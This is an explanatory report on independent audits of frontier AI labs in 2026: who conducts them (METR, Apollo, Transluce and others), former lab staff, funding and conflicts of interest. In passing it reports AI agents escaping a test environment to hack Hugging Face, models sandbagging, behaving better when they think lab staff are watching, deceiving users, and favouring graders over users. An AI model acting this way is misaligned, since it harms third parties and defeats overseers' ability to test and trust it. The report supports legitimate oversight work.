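# Independent audits of frontier AI models by former lab staff: who conducts them, who pays, and how findings reach the public

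## What an independent audit of a frontier model is

An independent audit of a frontier AI model is a check of the model, or of the company that built it, by outsiders who reach their own conclusions. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs. Former lab staff founded a number of the auditing organizations, other organizations employ a few, and some former staff publish alone. Other auditors have never worked at a lab.

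In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit should involve.

### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a general-purpose model. The developer first collects and cleans the data. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model (its weights) when it makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the resulting base model, for instance by rewarding outputs the developer wants and penalising others. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before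 they answer or act. This text is valuable to auditors. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), reading it allowed outside testers to catch models deliberately underperforming in cases that might otherwise have stayed hidden.

A lab saves versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and outsiders who test the model before its release work on one of these. By then the lab's own staff may already be using the model, which is called internal deployment. External deployment opens the model to customers or the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns different safeguards to each phase: closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. (Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims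 or behaviour that its developers did not intend.) Internal deployment matters because outsiders cannot always try a lab's best model. On 15 July 2026, the date Anthropic's August risk report covers, the company was using its most capable model only internally.

The public learns about a model mainly from documents that the lab itself writes. A system card, published with the model, describes the lab's tests and the risks it found, and sometimes summarizes outside tests. A risk report argues how dangerous the lab's models are and why. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted such arguments earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for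 structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards and penalties. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power.

### Four kinds of outside work

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research group, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the model was supposedly talking to. Krywko reported that the models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but they cast some doubt on evaluations, since a model that behaves better with people it takes for lab staff may behave worse elsewhere.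 Older models sometimes revealed in their chains of thought that they had recognised the person, but according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

In a review, the lab does the testing and outsiders examine its methods or reasoning. In an early case, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests frontier models, read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's risk report. It published its assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the day the report came out. Reviews also make sense where outsiders could not realistically repeat the work. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify,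 OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to see how far a malicious user could get. Few organisations outside the big labs have the infrastructure for that, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. A review on paper is weak in one respect, because documents describe how safeguards should work. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, concedes that reviewers who do no testing of their own have limited insight into how the safeguards perform under stress.

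An incident investigation begins after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) escaped their test environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. On 28 July, METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another research organisation, then worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and, as Fortune (2026) reported, had limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The company under investigation therefore chose the dates to be examined, although many of the key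 events fell in that week.

An audit of the whole organisation examines how a lab manages risk across everything it builds and uses. The nearest example so far is a pilot that METR ran in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. The pilot covered only the danger that AI agents inside a lab might start a "rogue deployment", running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot as "entity-based rather than model-specific" and independent of any product release. It also states that the pilot was not built for strong accountability. Any company could have dropped out partway through, silently and for any reason.

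METR has done all four kinds of work. It published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. People use the word "audit" loosely for all four kinds, which is one reason to define it.

### The definition of frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding definition of a frontier AI audit. Third parties rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a lab says it used in training. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

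Brundage and colleagues think labs should publish more, but that this would not be enough to replace audits. Some details are legitimately secret because competitors or criminals could use them, and many mean little without expert interpretation. A lab may also keep its most dangerous systems in-house, and testing the public product will not reveal them.

The definition is also distinctive in covering the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues worry about what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the risk. A lab runs many models at once, including versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a sound verdict on the flagship may not apply to the rest. The same checkpoint can become riskier after an audit if the lab relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. A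 thief who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor inspected. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine computing hardware and governance alongside the models. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the lab never announced. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and under what incentives, helps an auditor judge how far to trust it.

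The authors wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in this sense did not yet exist. Yet they also counted METR's review of the Anthropic pilot report among the first audits at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. They probably meant that there had been a few early audits but the practice was not yet established. Most outside evaluators at the time had only the access of an ordinary user.

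### Labs that test themselves, and contractors

A lab's own safety team knows its systems far better than any outsider, but it works for a company that wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a deadline, and the tendency of close-knit groups to stop voicing doubts. Readers of a system card often cannot tell how the lab ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues also note that government institutes in the United States and Britain tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

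Outsiders hired by a lab are not necessarily auditing it. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" among the uses of third parties, meaning that a contractor designs a specialised test or adds capacity when the lab's own team is stretched. The forum says this is less about checking the lab's claims. OpenAI used outsiders this way on a large scale before launching GPT-4o. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on successive versions for several months before launch. Their work fed into OpenAI's own risk assessment.

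How much the public learns then depends largely on the contract. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which class the tester's work product as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI says that it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on results, and several outside organisations have published reports after such a review. But if a contractor reports only to the lab, it can find a serious danger without the public learning of it. Brundage and colleagues propose that the full audit report go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else receives a summary or redacted version.

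### Origins, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI has used outside testing before release since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The company says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints ever since. The arrangement was voluntary, and no outside body set its terms.

Several people who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI left during 2024, and some of them took up the question of who should check the labs. The clearest example is Miles Brundage, lead author of the January 2026 definition, who left in October 2024 after seven years as a policy researcher and an adviser on preparing for human-like AI. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," he said of the labs in an interview with Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. He created the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI),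 which promotes audits and works on standards for them but does not plan to conduct any.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each promised outside evaluators access close to that of their own staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. Within two days, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the access fell well short of the promise.

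### Why auditors draw on former insiders, and why that raises doubts

An auditor with access to a company still has to know where to look. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar point to NPR about interviews with employees: "They tell you what you're missing."

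Former employees bring some of this knowledge with them. They are likely to know what records a lab keeps, which team would have run a given test, and which public assurances their colleagues doubted. Brundage told Kahn that current and former lab employees who donate to AVERI "know where the bodies are buried", and the same reasoning applies to auditors. Barring anyone who has worked at a lab would also shrink an already small pool of candidates. Kahn noted that few people have both the technical and governance expertise the work needs, and that the labs lure many of them away with lucrative offers.

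Loyalty may make it hard for former staff to criticise a lab. Chiodo expects auditors who get a desk inside a lab and go to the Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were talking about auditors who work inside a lab temporarily, and someone who spent years at the company has had longer to make friends there. Other former staff left in anger. Someone who resigned in protest may read ambiguous evidence harshly, and the lab can dismiss a sound finding by pointing to the resignation. Former staff may also hold shares in the company or owe it a duty of confidentiality.

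Auditors who have never worked at a lab would still face this problem, because any auditor of non-public systems needs the labs' cooperation. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its four-lab pilot, including how readily it objected to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main question.

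Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods, which are required gaps between working for a company and auditing it, or the reverse. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But inside knowledge goes out of date quickly in this industry, so a gap long enough to weaken a former employee's loyalty to a lab could also leave them knowing mainly how the lab used to work.

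## The organisations and individuals who do the work

Former lab staff founded or co-founded METR, AVERI and Goodfire, three of the seven organisations below. The founders of the other four came mainly from universities or nonprofit research groups, although Apollo Research has a former OpenAI researcher on its board and Transluce has had at least one on its staff.

| Organisation | Legal form | Founders and their earlier work | What it does | Link to former lab staff |
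|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Beth Barnes (OpenAI) | Tests models, reviews risk reports, investigates incidents | Founded by them |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Marius Hobbhahn (doctoral research in machine learning) and others | Tests models for hidden aims; sells a monitoring tool | One on its board |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Jacob Steinhardt (UC Berkeley), Sarah Schwettmann (MIT) | Studies model behaviour, investigates incidents, builds open tools | Has employed them |
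| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Eric Ho and Dan Balsam (a recruitment start-up), Tom McGrath (Google DeepMind) | Analyses the internal workings of models | Co-founded by one |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Buck Shlegeris (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and others | Researches ways to control untrustworthy AI; joined one investigation | None found |
| AVERI | Nonprofit | Miles Brundage (OpenAI) and others | Works on audit standards and policy | Founded by them |
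| Nightingale | Research group | Sydney Von Arx (METR) | Researches alignment tests; criticises access terms | None found |

### METR and Redwood Research

METR began as the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI employee, built the evaluation team, which tested GPT-4 before its release. The team became a separate organisation at the end of 2023 and took the name METR.

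Much of METR's work is still testing new models. In June 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks that it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon" (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes about half the time. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and access to raw chains of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to the questionnaire from METR's four-lab pilot, so METR could compare its test results with those answers.

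METR has also begun to examine how the labs do their research. In November 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reported that the findings raised concern about how close the top companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field were calling for regulation.

Redwood Research, which lent one of its researchers to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, is mainly a research organisation rather than a standing auditor. It specialises in AI control, the design of monitoring and restrictions that would hold even if a model tried to get round them. That is useful background for working out how a group of agents got out of a test environment. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, so its money does not come from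 audit fees.

### Apollo Research

Apollo, which started in May 2023, concentrates on the danger it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Apollo Research (2024) described teams for evaluations and for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and a small governance team. For the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, Apollo's researchers built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived the people it was working for.

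Apollo soon began working with the labs as well as testing their models. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release in 2024, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Apollo and OpenAI have also tested training methods meant to prevent scheming. In another joint project, they found that models could increasingly favour their grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents this shared work as the foundation for sending six people into OpenAI for four months. The assessors therefore bring useful experience of OpenAI's methods, but Apollo helped to study some of those methods, so it is closer to them than an accountant would normally be to a client's books.

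In January 2026 Apollo left the charity that had acted as its legal host and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its evaluations was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. A separate product team now builds Watcher, a tool for catching dangerous behaviour by AI coding agents. Apollo said it would prioritise customers at the frontier of building or using such agents, so a company it tests could in principle also be its customer.

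To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and a future sixth, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. His mandate is unusual for a company director, but the other two board members could still outvote him.

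### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce's founders are academics. Jacob Steinhardt taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann was a researcher at MIT. Its early staff included Neil Chowdhury, who had worked on dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI. The group studies problems such as manipulation, child safety and agents that go beyond their instructions. It also builds tools for other researchers, including Docent, which helps people search long records of what an AI agent did.

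Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December 2026, to examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded). Weaknesses in those evaluations would affect every model that OpenAI has cleared with them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

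Goodfire is the least typical of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. It specialises in interpretability, and Tom McGrath, one of its three founders, previously worked on the subject at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI its researchers will analyse models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training runs. According to the OpenAI announcement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

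Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he is right about that. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company fix its training is a different job from telling the public whether the company's claims are true. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The sale would have made an outside assessor part of the company it was assessing.

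### AVERI and Nightingale

In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AVERI a think tank but also mentions plans for pilot audits with companies, to show that such audits can be done. AVERI had completed none when it launched in January 2026 and does not appear to have published an audit of any company since.

AVERI's influence so far has come through standards that other organisations use. It is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and some of its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1. Transluce has said it will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Brundage regards AEF-1 as an early "bronze standard". A "gold standard" would have to settle practical questions, such as when a company should open its training records to an auditor and whether the auditor should work on a company laptop.

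AVERI also builds tools. Sean McGregor, a staff member, released BenchRisk, which grades the quality of tests of AI systems. An auditor could apply it to a lab's confidential tests and publish the grade without revealing the questions. In the longer term, Brundage envisions something like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that has inspected financial auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. AVERI would take on part of that role using only "soft pressure", and would then judge the work of organisations like METR and Apollo.

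Nightingale is one of the more persistent critics of OpenAI's embedded assessments. Its founder, Sydney Von Arx, studied computational biology at Stanford and co-founded the Atlas Fellowship. METR's *Sydney Von Arx* lists her as a former member of its technical staff who worked on adversarial stress-testing, which means trying to defeat safety measures to find their weak points. Neither that profile nor the one at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, lists a job at a lab. MATS's *Sydney Von Arx* describes a proposed research project to measure how well a model would have to reason to scheme without getting caught.

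In November Von Arx told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected the relationships to deepen. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Nightingale's researchers were warning that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. Von Arx's criticism is well informed partly because she has done this kind of work. But her former employer takes part in the programme she criticises, so questions about loyalty to old colleagues apply to former auditors too.

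### How many people do this work

There seems to be no worldwide count of the people who do these audits. Adding up the organisations' staff lists would overstate the number, because Apollo and Goodfire also employ people to build and sell products, and Redwood's researchers spend most of their time on other work.

The teams whose size is public are small. Brundage named six colleagues at AVERI's launch, and Kahn reported that its fundraising target would pay for 14 staff over two years. Three people carried out the on-site Hugging Face investigation. Apollo's team of six assessors is comparatively large, and it is examining a company where 394 employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development.

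### Former staff who publish alone

Some former employees work on their own. Steven Adler, the best known, spent about four years at OpenAI, where he led work on testing for dangerous capabilities, and left in late 2024. He now writes a newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, where he comments on the labs' safety practices and publishes his own experiments with models that anyone can use.

Unlike the embedded assessors, Adler does not need a lab to approve his drafts, but working this way limits him to public information. He does know how OpenAI used to run its tests, which gives him an advantage over other outsiders.

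Other former staff mostly give evidence from memory or argue about policy. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They used the brief to accuse OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Fortune reported that the group included Adler, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry, and that these five also signed an open letter on the same subject less than two weeks later. A court or regulator can learn from such interventions what a company once promised its staff, but they are not audits, because nobody tests a current system or checks a specific safety claim.

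### Former lab staff in government

The government testing institutes in Britain and the United States have also recruited from the labs. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined what is now the UK AI Security Institute as research director. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI.

In the United States the equivalent body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Christiano joined its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and became a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he has worked on evaluating frontier models, including capabilities relevant to national security. CAISI's testing depends on a mix of skills that few former lab staff would have alone. When it examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, its team combined cybersecurity specialists with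 experts in the security of AI agents. OpenAI gave the team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team then attacked the released version, looking for vulnerabilities.

Government testers do not depend on labs for business, which removes one source of pressure. But they often work at these institutes only briefly, and their next job may well be at a lab.

### Movement in both directions

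Departures from OpenAI were heaviest in 2024. Kokotajlo, one of those who left, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

People also move from the auditors to the labs. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo in 2023 and was among the first researchers to notice that models were becoming aware of being tested. He later joined OpenAI, where he worked on evaluations of its models. Jasmine Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help run its safety-case programme. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, a rival lab, before he joined OpenAI. The three give these histories in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026.

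Because of this movement, the two sides of an investigation often know each other's work well. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also took part from inside the company. This probably helped the investigators a great deal, since they had little time on the premises and needed someone who understood their requests. The movement also means that a handful of people, many of whom have written papers together, account for much of the contact between the labs and their auditors.

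Christiano has worked in more parts of this system than anyone else. After OpenAI, ARC and the US government, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. A committee of that board is due to receive the unredacted version of Transluce's findings, and assessors can bring it disputes about access. Few directors could be better equipped to read an audit of a frontier model. But METR, which grew out of ARC, Christiano's own organisation, is now assessing OpenAI, whose parent he helps to govern.

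### Whether safety staff should leave the labs

Whether to work inside or outside a lab became a public argument in autumn 2026. On 3 October David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had quit OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) identified him as the former leader of transparency work on the company's safety team. He had spent three and a half years there and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Much of what the public knew about the safety of OpenAI's models therefore came from reports he had written.

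Robinson complained more about OpenAI's culture than about any missing rule. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer works as the systems become more capable. His example was the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. An outsider who reads only a lab's written procedures could easily miss this kind of problem.

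OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reported that in the same week the company had shelved the launch of its Astra model after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests. That is some evidence against Robinson's picture of a company rushing from one launch to the next, but he was describing years of habit, which one shelved launch does not outweigh. The safety team had also just been reorganised. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the team's head, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president.

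Five days after Robinson's essay, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio made the general case for leaving in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He had already created one place for such people to go, a nonprofit that he presented in *Introducing LawZero* as a research organisation that would put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. Departures on any scale would also help auditors recruit, because they compete with the labs for the same few candidates.

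The best case for staying at OpenAI comes from Korbak and two colleagues, whom the company had just dismissed. They do not mention Bengio, but they call researchers inside the company "a frontline defense against things going wrong" and argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else. They urge their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. Insiders can also act together. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* carried weight because its 394 signatories still worked at OpenAI. If the most safety-minded people resign, their replacements may care less about safety.

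Outside audits depend on some safety staff staying at the lab, because auditors need well-informed contacts there, as Korbak was for METR. A lab that had lost most of its safety staff could still admit auditors, but the auditors would have to rely on people there who knew less about the risks or were less interested in exposing them.

All of this assumes that insiders can speak without losing their jobs. Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal left former coworkers afraid to speak and unsure what contact with outside organisations OpenAI still allowed. If that fear lasts, Bengio's argument becomes much stronger, because a safety researcher who stays and keeps quiet is of little use to an auditor. Where a researcher is most useful probably also depends on the job. Someone who runs a lab's monitoring or answers its auditors' questions has to be inside the lab, but a researcher who mainly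 studies published models could do much the same work at Transluce or Redwood.

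## Who pays for the audits

Audits mainly need skilled people, and the labs largely set what it costs to hire them. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a 2025 appeal to donors, Barnes wrote that METR could best publish more and better research by hiring more researchers, but that fundraising limited its hiring because pay at AI companies was soaring. Whoever funds these salaries gains some influence over the auditor, even without asking for anything in return.

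### Philanthropy

Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative raised about $38 million for a collaboration with the research institute RAND on tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. METR's other listed donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and funds that pool many people's gifts.

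METR takes no money from AI companies and now also refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. In 2025, Barnes said METR was open to donations from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Transluce accepts donations from lab employees and publishes the amounts as a share of its revenue. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations with no conditions attached, and none came from the labs themselves. Transluce also refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits.

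Those rules cannot remove every kind of dependence. Much of a lab employee's wealth is probably in the company's shares, so more than a third of Transluce's income may depend on how well two companies it evaluates perform. The goodwill of people at the labs also matters. When Transluce sought $11 million for a year's work, including $2 million through the donation site Manifund, its appeal cited endorsements from a co-founder of OpenAI and a researcher at Anthropic.

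AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by January 2026. According to Kahn, its funders include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, an insurance company, and current and former lab employees below executive rank. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of the money, but he does not give the lab employees' share in his launch post.

Foundations have a large advantage over labs as funders because they have no product for the auditor to approve. But a foundation can decline to renew a grant, and an auditor that depends on grants will learn which risks its donors care about. An auditor that relied on donors worried about AI escaping human control might neglect fraud or child safety without anyone telling it to.

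### Whether the donors are neutral

Some critics think philanthropy only hides the industry's influence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the money and staff behind the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He says billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react to the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures".

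Some early investors in Anthropic also fund donors to two of the best-known bodies in AI auditing, METR and AVERI. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which supports AVERI.

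Bak-Coleman anticipated the objection that some of these donors had moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. The objection is fair as far as personal profit goes, although a charity that holds lab shares has more to give away when the lab does well. He answers that he is describing how the funding is structured, and that public trust depends on how independent the evaluators look as well as on how they behave. He gives no case in which a donor changed a finding.

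METR has replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and close-knit. This explains why the same names keep appearing, but it would not reassure someone who thinks the whole community has a blind spot.

Donors' beliefs may matter more than any shares they hold in AI labs. Curi reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety. A donor who fears AI might reward alarming findings, and one with shares in a lab might prefer reassuring ones. It is hard to tell from a finding which pressure, if either, influenced it. METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's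 research worried safety advocates, but investors may well have seen it as good news for Anthropic, which listed on the stock market shortly afterwards.

METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, sensibly tests staff conflicts by whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less after reading the full details. Applied to donors, this test would at least require evaluators to publish their major donors' stakes in the labs. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains that the forum's AEF-1 standard lets evaluators leave those stakes undisclosed. He is right that this is a gap, and it would be easy to close. Still, a donor with a small stake in one lab has much less power over an auditor than the lab itself, which can choose a different auditor next time.

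### Fees from the lab under audit

Labs could pay for their own audits, as companies normally pay their own financial auditors. The company that creates the risk would then pay to have it checked, and the supply of audits could grow with the number of models, which donations may not allow. Apollo relied on a similar argument about demand when it became a for-profit company.

An auditor may go easy on a lab that pays it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings. OpenAI says it already follows this rule. But an auditor paid a flat fee still has a reason to go easy on the lab, because it wants the next contract, and both sides know this without discussing it.

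Transluce would accept a fee if both it and the lab disclosed the payment, but it had done no paid evaluations as of 3 November 2026. On 13 November, it announced that neither it nor its staff would take payment from OpenAI for their six-week pilot.

Brundage also warns that if demand for audits grows quickly, auditors might turn out many poor ones to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit. A lab that only needed a certificate would have little reason to object.

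### Free models and computing power

Auditors that refuse money from a lab often accept free use of its products. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies meter use of their models). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied it with access and tokens. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits for using their models, but none of them is on its published list of donors. OpenAI is paying for the computing in Transluce's pilot and providing devices and a temporary workspace.

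Barnes named free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives. She also said that several labs gave METR continuing free access for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them. This research access deserves more suspicion than free access for an evaluation. Only OpenAI can let an outsider test an unreleased OpenAI model, and charging for the test would merely use up the auditor's budget. Free tokens for general research are closer to a gift, because METR could in principle buy them. If a lab withdrew them, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less research.

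Disclosure helps a little. Transluce's policy is to disclose free computing in any research that uses it. Readers can then see that a lab helped, but not whether the auditor softened its wording to keep that help. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the hope of future access may influence a current evaluation.

A legal right to access would address this problem better. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Kahn describes it, labs whose models could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing. Providing access still costs the lab money, but an auditor has less reason to be grateful for access the lab was expected to give.

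### Investors and products

Apollo and Goodfire have investors, who expect the companies to grow. Apollo Research raised its first round from a group led by the venture firm 50Y, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. That money funds its product work, while philanthropy continues to support its governance team and some of its research. The new company also had to buy its intellectual property from Apollo's old nonprofit, and an outside valuation firm set the price.

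Apollo sells a monitoring tool, Watcher, which could influence what it reports. An alarming report about AI coding agents could help sell the tool, and a harsh audit could offend a lab if that lab had become a large customer. The AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators working inside a lab do no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Apollo keeps its product team separate from its researchers, but the company still depends on both.

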